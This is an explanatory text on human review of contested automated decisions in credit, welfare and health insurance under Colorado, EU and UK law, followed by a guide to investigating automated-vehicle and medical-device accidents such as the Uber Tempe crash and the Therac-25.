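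Some decisions cause harm while they are being contested, and suspending them can prevent it. A benefits agency can keep paying during a review, and a delivery platform can keep a courier's account open, but suspending a loan refusal achieves little because the applicant still has no loan. A claimant who loses 300 a week would be about 1,900 short after a 45-day review, enough to put her behind with the rent. If the agency keeps paying and its decision is upheld, it has to recover the same sum. Before anyone examines the merits, whoever decides on suspension must see when the decision takes effect and what the person stands to lose. According to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*, the August draft instructed operators to suspend the adverse outcome during review when possible.

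Next, an engineer replays the decision, and the reviewer sees the stored inputs, the versions, and the original and replayed results. If the results differ, the bank can't reliably say why it refused her and should decide the application afresh. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, the statute behind the rules, requires operators to keep records of their compliance for at least three years. It suggests version identifiers and changelogs but doesn't mention inputs or a working copy of the model, so a bank might comply and still be unable to replay a decision.

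The reviewer then compares the raw data with the applicant's evidence. She needs the bureau's full reply so that she can check the other customer's birth date against the applicant's identity document. Once she accepts that the defaults belong to someone else, the engineer reruns the model without them and gets 0.45, below the threshold of 0.6. He should use the version that made the original decision. A newer version might return 0.65 because the bank has become more cautious, but that would not justify the earlier refusal. Under the Colorado statute, people can have facts corrected, but not opinions, predictions or scores. The applicant can therefore insist that the defaults be removed, but has to rely on a reconsideration of the decision to remove the score of 0.8.

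The reviewer must also have authority to depart from the model. The statute defines meaningful human review as review by a trained person who can approve, modify or override the decision, considers the available primary evidence and "does not default to the system output". She must be able to learn the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of input and the principal factors behind it. For the bank, the limitations would include the model's high error rate for recently self-employed people. According to MultiState, the August draft also called for a reviewer independent of the original decision where feasible, and barred the use of ADMT to assist the review. A strict reading of that bar might rule out rerunning the model on corrected data, although a rerun is often the quickest way to show that an error mattered. The bank could withhold the rerun's result until the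 reviewer has written down her own view of the evidence.

The second reviewer should answer each point the applicant raised in her reasons, so she needs the first reviewer's grounds as well as the applicant's letter. If the bank replies only "We have reviewed your application and our decision stands", no one can check whether a review took place. A useful reply would say that the birth dates differ, that the bank has removed both defaults and that it now approves the loan.

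The remedy should put the applicant where she would have been without the error. If interest rates have risen from 6 to 7 per cent since the refusal, a new offer at the current rate would cost her roughly 100 more in the first year on a loan of 10,000. The reviewer therefore needs to know the original terms. The reviewer also needs to know who else received the decision or the false data, because another lender may have relied on them.

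Finally, the bank looks for other people affected by the same fault. Here it can search all stored applications for any whose birth date differs from the one in the bureau's reply, rerun the model on corrected data and contact the people whose result changes. The reviewer needs access to those records, or a colleague with access who must act on her request. If the bank corrects only this case, anyone else who was confused with a namesake has to discover the fault themselves.

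### Rights to human review at the end of 2026

If an automated decision is based on a contract or consent, Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives people the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If a separate law authorises the decision, that law must provide safeguards. The article sets no deadline for the review and doesn't require the decision to be suspended during it. Under guidelines from the European data protection authorities, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all relevant data.

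The SCHUFA ruling affects whom the applicant can ask. Before the ruling, a credit agency could reply that it only supplied a score, and the bank could reply that one of its employees had made the decision, even though the employee had little information besides the score. The Court now treats a score as a decision when the bank draws strongly on it, so the agency itself can be required to provide the applicant with the safeguards.

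The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22 of the GDPR, with effect from February 2026. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions without fitting them into one of the GDPR's narrow exceptions, though stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must still inform people about these decisions, let them comment on and contest the outcome, and provide human intervention. A decision counts as automated if no person was meaningfully involved, so the rules still apply to a bank whose clerk confirms every score without reading it.

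The EU's Platform Work Directive gives stronger protection to couriers, drivers and others who find work through apps. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can ask for a review, and the platform must give a substantiated written reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation. It must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, and if necessary change the system or stop using it.

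Most EU countries missed the 2 December 2026 deadline for writing these rights into national law. Two days later, 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), a Hungarian news report based on an EUobserver survey, listed only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia as having done so. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the directive. Human Rights Watch's *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections* (2026) reported in late November that eight governments, including Germany's, had not even published a draft. Workers generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so a courier in Berlin whose account is closed by a platform's algorithm still has to rely on the GDPR and existing German law.

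In the United States, the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 covers federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to introduce minimum practices, including timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. They had to stop using any system that didn't comply, unless their chief AI officer granted a waiver. The memorandum doesn't bind private banks or insurers, and members of the public can't sue under it.

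Colorado has the broadest state law on the subject, although it is narrower than the comprehensive AI act that the legislature passed in 2024 and repealed before it took effect. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) explains that the replacement, signed on 14 May 2026, drops the duty of care against algorithmic discrimination and the annual impact assessment. For decisions made from 1 January 2027, operators must instead explain an adverse outcome within 30 days and, on request, offer data correction and human review. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) notes that these duties apply even when a person reviews every output before deciding. California's new rules start on the same day but cover only systems that decide without human involvement. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) reports that California businesses must let people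 either opt out of such systems or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision, with some exceptions, such as in hiring.

Under the Colorado right, operators owe human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The August draft reversed the presumption for severe and irreversible denials of basic needs, according to MultiState. The state adopted final rules in November, and PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* notes that they specify when a company may decline a request.

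Enforcement is also uncertain because the AI company xAI is challenging the law in federal court. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask for an injunction, and the attorney general cannot enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on that request. Jones Walker adds that the court's order also covers violations committed in the meantime, and that the statute gives individuals no new right to sue. An applicant whom a bank refuses in January 2027 may therefore have a right to human review that neither she nor the attorney general can enforce.

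### Michigan, Australia and Medicare Advantage

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system for detecting benefit fraud that used programmed rules, not machine learning. MiDAS compared claimants' reports with employers' records and sent questionnaires about any mismatch, often to online accounts that people had stopped checking. It treated a failure to reply as grounds for a finding of fraud. The agency could then demand the benefits back with a penalty of four times the amount, so a supposed overpayment of $1,000 became a debt of $5,000 before interest. It also seized wages and tax refunds.

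An early state review of 22,427 automated findings found that 93 per cent were wrong. Charette reported fuller results in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018. The software made 40,195 findings alone, and 85 per cent of them were wrong. Staff had some involvement in another 22,589, of which 44 per cent were wrong. Errors were therefore still very common when staff were involved, and their involvement may not explain the lower rate, because they may have received different cases. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

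Robodebt, the Australian scheme for recovering welfare payments, didn't involve machine learning either. From 2015 the government took people's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26 and compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits while correctly reporting no income. Averaging made it look as if she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including when she was out of work. The government then told her to disprove the debt, which could require payslips from years before.

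A federal judge found in 2021 that the Australian government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. From 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, had repeatedly ruled that averaging income could not prove a debt. The people who appealed got their remedy. The department did not appeal against the rulings, but it also did not apply their reasoning to everyone else or take the final step of searching for others affected. It kept using averages until late 2019.

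Medicare Advantage plans, which are private insurance for older and disabled Americans, handle appeals on a much larger scale. The insurers must often approve a treatment in advance, and KFF, a health-policy research organisation, counted about 4.1 million full or partial denials in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed about 11.5 per cent of them, and the insurers fully or partly reversed just over 80 per cent of the denials appealed. The figures don't separate denials that involved machine learning from the rest, so they can't show whether models make better or worse decisions than staff.

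A lawsuit filed in 2023 concerns UnitedHealth's nH Predict, a model that uses data from past patients to estimate how long someone will need care after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs claim that the model has an error rate of over 90 per cent because over 90 per cent of appealed denials were reversed. They also say that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal. UnitedHealth denies that the model makes coverage decisions. If both of the plaintiffs' figures are right and refer to the same denials, appeals have established that about 0.18 per cent of all denials were wrong and about 0.02 per cent were right. The error rate among the other 99.8 per cent cannot be inferred from these appeals.

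### Estimating the errors nobody appeals

An operator can estimate how many unappealed decisions were wrong by re-checking a random sample of them. Suppose a bank issues 10,000 refusals. Applicants appeal against 200, and the bank overturns 120 of those. It then re-checks 400 of the other 9,800, chosen at random, and finds that 20, or 5 per cent, were wrong. If the same share holds for all the unappealed refusals, about 490 of them are wrong.

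| | Refusals | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appealed | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| Not appealed | 9,800 | about 490 | 5% |
| All | 10,000 | about 610 | 6.1% |

An estimated 6.1 per cent of all refusals were wrong. Looking only at the appeals would give 60 per cent, and treating every unappealed refusal as correct would give 1.2 per cent. The appeals revealed 120 of the estimated 610 errors, about a fifth. These estimates are uncertain because the sample is small. The 95 per cent Wilson interval for 20 errors in 400 runs from 3.3 to 7.6 per cent, which puts the number of errors without an appeal between roughly 320 and 745. Appeals would then have revealed between 14 and 27 per cent of all errors.

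The estimate is probably still too low, because someone re-checking a file usually can't see the documents that an appellant could produce and the bank has never seen. The bank could write to the 400 people and ask them to confirm their data, although some won't answer.

Successful appeals also misrepresent how common each kind of error is. Suppose mistaken identity caused 100 of the 610 errors and a misreading of irregular income caused the other 510. People easily notice a stranger's debts, so 80 of the first group appeal successfully, compared with 40 of the second. Mistaken identity then accounts for two thirds of the successful appeals but only about a sixth of the errors. A bank that prioritized by counting successful appeals would fix the smaller problem first, and a model retrained on those cases would reflect the same imbalance.

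### Reviewers who agree with the model

Both the appeals and the re-check depend on reviewers recognising errors. Earlier experiments with clinicians gave reason to doubt that they will, because wrong advice from a model often lowered the clinicians' accuracy. In 2022 Ben Green examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies can therefore legitimise faulty systems.

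Reviewers may rarely override a system for reasons other than deference. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a points system, without machine learning, to sort unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but according to the Panoptykon Foundation they did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases. The clerks may have deferred to the system or had no time to question it, or the system may have been nearly always right.

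Better evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a statistical model's score to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. A technical fault caused the software to display some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they didn't know about the fault. They also had the caller's account and other records to judge by. This supports showing reviewers the primary evidence. But the study covers only one office, and the staff were making first decisions, not reviewing a colleague's refusal.

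The order in which a reviewer sees information probably matters too. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested several ways of making 199 participants think before they accepted an AI's advice, such as having them decide first. These participants followed wrong advice less often than those who simply saw the advice with an explanation, but they still sometimes followed it. They also liked the most effective designs least, so a bank shouldn't choose its review screen by asking staff which they prefer.

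The October version of Colorado's draft rules tried to address deference with a presumption. If a decision-maker sees a score and the decision matches it, the score is presumed to have influenced the decision, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus*. Employers could rebut this, for example with interview notes that document independent judgement. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that participants disagreed about whether to judge a review by its independence and quality or by whether the reviewer changes the outcome. Changed outcomes are a poor measure on their own, because a reviewer who overturns correct decisions would rate well.

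An operator can measure how much reviewers defer to the model by adding cases with a known answer to the queue. Suppose the bank adds 30 refusals that it knows to be wrong and 30 that it knows to be right, each with the model's score attached. If reviewers overturn 24 of the first 30 and none of the others, they catch about 80 per cent of errors. The earlier sample, in which they found 20 errors, would then probably contain about 25, and the estimated number of errors among all unappealed refusals would rise from 490 to about 610. The added cases have to resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to spot them.

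### Designing systems for dispute

The procedure described so far begins after the decision. *Shaping Our Tools* (2020) argues that professionals should be able to question a system while they are using it, and that later legal remedies are costly and deal with one case at a time. It argues that transparency and explanation are not enough, because a lawyer or doctor can receive both passively. The chapter's main example is software that helps lawyers select relevant documents during litigation.

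Alfrink and colleagues turned such ideas into a framework in *Contestable AI by Design* (2022). They derived five features of a contestable system from a review of the literature. Such a system has built-in safeguards, lets people control automated decisions interactively, explains its behaviour, accepts requests for human review and gives affected people or outsiders tools for scrutiny. They added six practices for developers and operators, including quality checks after deployment and oversight by third parties. In a later study, they made a concept video showing camera cars that the city of Amsterdam might use and ways for residents to object, then interviewed 17 civil servants about it. The interviews revealed practical obstacles to such a scheme but couldn't show whether it would correct more wrong decisions, because nobody had built it.

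Computational argumentation offers a more exact method. Leofante and colleagues made the case for it in *Contestable AI Needs Computational Argumentation* (2024). The software represents a decision as a network of arguments that support or attack one another, and calculates how strong each one is. In one common scheme, an argument with initial strength b, support s and attack a ends up with strength

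b + (1 − b)(s − a) if s ≥ a, and b − b(a − s) otherwise.

Suppose the claim "refuse the loan" starts with a strength of 0.5. Two recent defaults support it with strength 0.8 and a stable job attacks it with strength 0.3, so its final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The applicant then argues that the defaults belong to someone with a different birth date, and the reviewer gives this argument a strength of 0.9. The strength of the defaults falls from 0.8 to 0.08, and that of "refuse the loan" falls to 0.39. If the bank refuses above 0.6, she now gets the loan, and anyone can trace which argument changed the result. But if the reviewer gives her argument a strength of only 0.2, "refuse the loan" falls only to 0.67 and the bank still refuses. The dispute is then about whether 0.2 is the right strength, which the formula can't settle.

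Freedman and colleagues tested a version in which a language model writes the arguments and assigns their initial strengths. On three sets of factual claims, this version was about as accurate at judging truth as other ways of prompting the same models. They also proved that strengthening an argument in favour of a claim never makes the claim weaker, so a user can predict the direction of a correction's effect. The tests didn't involve people contesting real decisions. The method helps only if the network of arguments produces the decision. If a bank built such a network to imitate its existing credit model, an applicant could get the network's result changed and still be refused credit, because the model would be unchanged.

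## Investigating an accident with a vehicle, robot or medical device

When an applicant contests a refusal, she and the bank at least agree that the bank refused her. After an accident, people often disagree about what happened, and the person who knew most may be dead. An investigator has to reconstruct the events before explaining them. The work has six steps:

1. Preserve the data and the exact software.
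2. Combine all the recordings into one timeline.
3. Locate the stage that failed: sensing, classification, prediction, planning or human supervision.
4. Form hypotheses about why it failed.
5. Test them by replaying the recorded data and by changing the inputs in simulation.
6. Trace the failure to the design and management decisions that allowed it.

A crash in Tempe, Arizona, is among the best-documented examples. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV fitted with experimental driving software by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An Uber employee, called the vehicle operator, was sitting at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash.

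### Securing the evidence

Investigators should take the vehicle out of use at once, because continued use overwrites its recordings. They also need a copy of the software before anyone updates it. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* identifies the exact software release in the Tempe car, 2018.071.3p1, which also ran on Uber's other Volvos of the same model.

The manufacturer may hold the only usable copy of the data. According to evidence at a 2025 trial in Miami, a Tesla involved in a fatal crash in Florida in 2019 sent its data to the company within minutes of the collision and then deleted its own copy. Tesla told the victims' lawyers that it couldn't find the data, but their expert eventually recovered it from the car's computer. The jury held Tesla one third responsible for the crash.

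In Tempe, Uber gave the investigators a summary of its data and, when they asked, a playback of the sensor recordings. A manager from Uber's group and a director from Volvo also sat on the team that compiled the technical facts. Such arrangements give investigators expertise they lack, but also let companies with a stake in the outcome help interpret the evidence. The NTSB could partly check Uber's data against Volvo's own control modules, which had recorded 8 to 15 seconds around the impact and matched Uber's data on how the car moved. The modules did not record what Uber's software had detected, so that part of the timeline rests on Uber's data alone.

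Putting all the evidence on one timeline exposes contradictions. The operator told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet had logged no interaction for the previous 19 minutes. A streaming service's records showed that her account had been playing a television programme throughout the trip. Footage from a camera facing her showed that she had looked down towards where she had put her phone for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving.

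Video can also make a person look harder to see than they were. In the forward-facing recording, the pedestrian appears only about two seconds before the impact, which suggests that nobody could have seen her in time. But when police placed an officer with a bicycle at the same spot four nights later, a colleague in the Volvo could see the officer from 637 feet away. At its speed on the night of the accident, the car would have taken almost ten seconds to cover that distance.

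### The last six seconds in Tempe

The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The software then repeatedly changed its classification of her, based mostly on data from the car's lidar, which measures distances with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | First detection, by radar |
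| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around her |
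| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency; software withholds braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Warning sounds; software plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | | | Operator takes the wheel |

The woman was walking steadily across the road, but no row before the last second and a half shows the software predicting that she would enter the car's lane. Two design rules caused this. First, whenever the software changed an object's classification, it discarded the object's earlier positions. It needed at least two positions to calculate speed and direction, so after each change it treated her as stationary. Second, once it had kept the same classification long enough to collect new positions, it expected vehicles and bicycles to travel along their lane. It therefore alternated between predicting that she would stand still and predicting that she would move up the road beside the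 car.

The sensors worked, but the software's classification of the woman was unstable. The prediction stage turned that instability into a dangerous error, when it could instead have projected her path from her successive positions without knowing what she was.

At the planning stage, Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 m/s², about 70 per cent of what the car's brakes could achieve on a good surface, and allowed it to increase by only 5 m/s² each second. If avoiding a collision required more than these limits allowed, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and waited for the operator to act. Uber added this delay, which it called action suppression, because it worried about violent braking for false alarms. The operator got no warning when the delay began. After the delay, the software braked hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise,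 it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently.

The published speeds suggest that the one-second delay mattered less than it seems. The car was travelling at 43 mph when the delay began, 1.2 seconds before impact, and hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. If the software had started braking immediately within its limits, with deceleration increasing by 5 m/s² each second, the car would have slowed by ½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 m/s, or about 8 mph, and hit her at roughly 35 mph. After the crash, Uber allowed deceleration to increase by 20 m/s² each second. At that rate, braking would have reached the 7 m/s² cap after 0.35 seconds and slowed the car by about 7.2 m/s, or 16 mph, before impact. The car would then have hit her at about 27 mph or slightly less.

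To stop before reaching her within the original limits, the car needed to start braking a little over two seconds before the impact. The decisive errors therefore came earlier, while the software kept discarding her previous positions.

The operator also failed to supervise the vehicle over the same period, looking down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start braking in time to avoid her.

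### What the logs could not explain

The investigators used the logs to establish when the software detected the woman, what classifications it assigned her and when it withheld braking. They learned from Uber's description of the design why each new classification erased her tracking history. They did not need an explanation of a neural network for any of this.

They would have needed one to find out why the software never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to her crossing away from a crosswalk, since the design made no allowance for jaywalking. But according to the same report, the software could identify pedestrians in such places and only failed to assign them an expected destination. The missing allowance for jaywalking therefore explains a wrong prediction about someone already classified as a pedestrian, but not the wrong classification, unless the classifier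 itself used the map, which the NTSB does not say.

Several other hypotheses would fit the log. The bicycle may have changed her outline in the lidar data, which an investigator could test by removing the bicycle from a simulated scene. The training data may have contained few people pushing bicycles seen from the side, and the investigator could count those examples. The camera may have contributed less in the dark, which the investigator could test by simulating the same crossing in daylight. Neither NTSB report describes such tests.

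After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions even when its classification changes, which makes a wrong classification less dangerous whatever caused it. The NTSB similarly calls object identification difficult for any automated driving system and asks developers to add further layers of protection. An investigator who only wants to prevent a similar crash can therefore sometimes leave the network unexplained, but a developer who wants the car to recognise people pushing bicycles needs to explain why the network fails to do so.

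### Testing hypotheses by replay

Engineers can check the log of a crash by replaying it on the original software, as with a credit decision. They can also feed the recorded sensor data to a modified version to test whether the modification would have helped, but this works only until the modified software acts differently. If it brakes two seconds earlier, the car will be further back than it was in the recording, and the recorded images will no longer match what its cameras would see. To test what happens after that, engineers need a closed-loop simulation, which generates new sensor data from the car's new position. The result depends on how well the simulation imitates the sensors and the other people on the road.

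Uber replayed the Tempe crash with software from September 2018 and reported that this version recognised a pedestrian 88 metres away, predicted that she would cross and started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. But it combined the change to tracking history with an allowance for jaywalking, the end of the one-second delay and other updates, so the replay can't show which of them was necessary. Testing every combination of the three named changes would take eight runs. The engineers also knew about this crash when they developed the new version, so success on it is weak evidence of how the software would handle a different one.

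Uber's system switched off Volvo's standard emergency braking during automated driving, so Volvo simulated what that braking would have done in 20 variations of the woman's speed and angle. In 17, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, which is optimistic for a night-time crash. However, Thatcham Research, a British research centre, reached a similar result on a test track with a real Volvo and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. That result deserves more weight than Volvo's simulation because the test was physical and independent of the manufacturer.

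A replay may not reproduce a fault if it leaves out an input that helped cause it. Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993) describes such a case in conventional software. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. In March 1986, a machine in Tyler, Texas, stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" after its operator had corrected a typing error in a prescription. The manufacturer's engineers could not reproduce the fault, and the hospital resumed treatment. Within weeks, another patient received a fatal overdose, and the same operator saw the same message.

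The hospital's physicist then had her repeat what she had typed until they could produce the message at will. They found that it depended on how fast she typed. If she finished her correction within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets, the software did not register the change properly. Entering the same prescription slowly would not have revealed the fault, so a record of such a machine has to include the timing of each keystroke as well as the values entered.

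How a repair performs on the road also tests the diagnosis behind it. In September 2025 a driverless Waymo taxi in Atlanta drove around a school bus whose stop arm was out, and the federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation the next month. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 similar violations since the start of the school year, some of them after Waymo had updated its software to prevent them. Either the first diagnosis was incomplete or the update did not correct the fault it identified.

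Waymo recalled the software on more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025, and the NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026. The board usually takes one to two years to publish its findings. Its investigators can compare many failures with the many times the same software stopped correctly, an advantage they lacked in Tempe.

### Heat maps as evidence

Investigators can make heat maps of a car's camera images, like those clinicians saw on chest X-rays. *2.8 Explainability*, Omeiza and Kunze's University of York guidance on automated driving, explains that many of these maps use gradients, which software calculates backwards from the network's output to its input. Each pixel's gradient measures how much the output would change if that pixel changed very slightly.

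A gradient map is a poor measure of what the output depended on. Suppose a network adds 0.8 to its pedestrian score if it detects a head and 0.8 if it detects legs, but caps the score at 1. When both are visible, the sum is 1.6, so a slight change to either leaves the score at 1. Both gradients are therefore zero, and the map is blank over the whole person. Yet hiding the head and legs together would reduce the score to zero. An investigator who trusted the map would wrongly conclude that the pedestrian had no effect on the score.

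Even an accurate saliency map shows only which parts of an image the network was sensitive to. Investigators of the Tempe crash could not tell from a bright patch over the bicycle whether the bicycle's shape, its colour or its position beside a person had influenced the classification. They also could not tell whether the software would have braked if the bicycle had not been there.

Some heat maps barely depend on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image networks with random ones. Several methods produced very similar maps before and after the change, and these mostly traced edges in the picture. An expert witness who presents a heat map should first run this check and report the result.

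Changing the input and rerunning the stored version provides better evidence. If the software classifies the woman correctly once the bicycle is removed, the bicycle affected the classification for this version and this scene. The edit has to be realistic. Deleting the bicycle's lidar points without restoring the background behind them leaves a hole, which makes the scene unlike any in the training data, and the network might be responding to the hole. Several edits with the same result, such as replacing the bicycle with a pram or moving it to her other side, would strengthen the conclusion.

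Several such statements can be true at once. The car might have stopped if the bicycle had been absent, if the software had kept her earlier positions or if the operator had looked up. Investigators can confirm each statement by replay, but they can't use replay to choose which one to call the cause, because that depends on what people should have done differently. No one could reasonably have expected the woman to leave her bicycle at home, but Uber could have kept the tracking history.

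McDermid and colleagues warn that explanations which look more rigorous and complete than they are lead to unjustified trust. The risk is especially high in court, where a coloured image can easily seem more objective than testimony. The safest use of attribution is to suggest which inputs to change in a replay, whose results then provide the evidence.

### When regulators hear only part of the story

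On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi hit her too, then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over with her trapped underneath. She survived with injuries.

Investigators have to establish both whether any car could have avoided a person thrown in front of it and why this car drove on after hitting her. On the second question, the engineering consultancy Exponent found that the software had failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her and was wrong about the car's own position (Carrier Management, 2024). Because of these errors, the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. Anyone who heard only about the first moments of the accident would have investigated the other driver and missed Cruise's clearest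 failure.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel reviewed Cruise's conduct after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with a California regulator. By the morning after the accident, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, but company leaders were preoccupied with correcting news reports that their car had caused the first collision. In meetings with officials that day, staff planned to play a 45-second video of the whole accident and let the "video speak for itself", and they did not mention the dragging. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly or in full. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit. The department said that it had learned of the dragging from another agency.

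The reviewers read more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people, but still could not establish which video the department had seen. Giving both sides the same written timeline of every contact and every movement of the car would have prevented the dispute.

According to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*, a report that Cruise filed with NHTSA also left out the dragging. In *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the U.S. Attorney's Office announced that Cruise had been charged with providing a false record. Cruise agreed to pay $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement, which will run for three years according to Claims Journal (2024). The commercial damage was far greater. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive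 resigned, nine executives were dismissed and the company lost 24 per cent of its workforce.

Bryant Walker Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that the clients of the law firm that conducted the review included both Cruise and GM. The firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not cover GM's. The reviewers also interviewed no regulators, so their account of the meetings comes mainly from Cruise's employees and documents. When a company pays for the investigation, readers should check whom the investigators did not interview.

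### Staged accidents with robots

An accident with a robot in a private home may leave much less evidence than one with a car on a city street. In *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), Winfield and colleagues imagine an elderly woman who lives with a care robot. A neighbour finds her collapsed on the floor while the robot, which should have called for help, wanders aimlessly. They propose staging such accidents, with volunteers playing the injured person, the witnesses and the investigators. The investigators would use interviews and data from an ethical black box, a recorder that Winfield and Jirotka suggested in 2017.

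In this case, the neighbour can describe the scene but not why the robot failed to call. A log could show whether the robot did not detect the fall, or detected it but lost its internet connection. The neighbour's account and the log might not settle whether the robot had knocked over the woman who fell, because a bump against a person can look much like a bump against a chair in the sensor data. To find that out, the investigators would need camera images, evidence from her injuries or her own account.

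In 2021, Webb, Winfield and colleagues described a version they ran online. Participants played witnesses to a scenario in which someone had been harmed near a robot that might have malfunctioned, and said what they would do, what they had noticed and what they thought had happened. The interviews produced useful testimony, but they tested a way of questioning witnesses, so they can't show how often investigators with a black box would find the right cause.

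A staged accident would be a good way to test whether the log helps investigators identify causes, because the organisers know what the causes were. They could give one team the log and another only the interviews, then compare how many causes each team identified correctly.

### Hindsight and the single root cause

People who know how something ended tend to think they could have predicted it. In a 1975 experiment by Baruch Fischhoff, participants read about an unfamiliar historical conflict and estimated how likely each possible outcome had been. Those told that a particular outcome had occurred rated it as more likely than other participants did, even when asked to ignore what they knew.

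A reader of the Tempe table can make the same mistake, because the reader knows that every row describes one woman crossing the road, whereas the software treated her as a new object in many of the rows. An investigator should judge the engineers by what they knew before the crash. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, which might have reassured the engineers. But Uber trained its operators to expect jaywalkers, and operators told the NTSB that they encountered jaywalkers on test drives. We can therefore conclude without hindsight that the risk was foreseeable.

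Naming one root cause can also leave other causes uncorrected. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because of her phone, and it listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. The operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors did not charge Uber. If Uber had acted only on the probable cause, it might have hired a more careful operator and left the software and working conditions as they were.

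The Therac-25 shows how such a narrow remedy can fail. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in 1985, the manufacturer could not reproduce the fault but suspected a small switch. It redesigned the switch mechanism and claimed to have made the machine at least 100,000 times safer, but more patients later received overdoses. An earlier model contained the same programming error as the Tyler machine, but independent hardware had stopped the error from harming anyone. The manufacturer left that protection out of the Therac-25, much as Uber switched off Volvo's emergency braking.

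Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the Therac-25 study, later developed Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST), which treats an accident as a failure of control rather than looking for a single cause. Every controller, whether a program, a person or an agency, needs a way to act and needs feedback about what is happening. CAST has five steps, and the NTSB's findings contain enough information to apply them to the Tempe crash.

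The first step is to define the loss and the hazard, and to record the events without judging anyone. In Tempe, the loss was the woman's death, and the hazard was a test car on course to hit a person with nobody intervening. The second step is to map who could have controlled that hazard, and the third is to examine each of those controllers in turn.

| Controller | Means of control | Feedback available | Weakness |
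|---|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Steering and braking | Radar, lidar, cameras | Discarded earlier positions; withheld emergency braking |
| Vehicle operator | Taking over the car | View of the road | Was watching her phone; got no alert when the delay began |
| Supervisors | Retraining or dismissal | Video of operators | Rarely watched it |
| Uber's management | Staffing, design limits, policies | Crash records, operators' reports | Had no safety division or dedicated safety manager |
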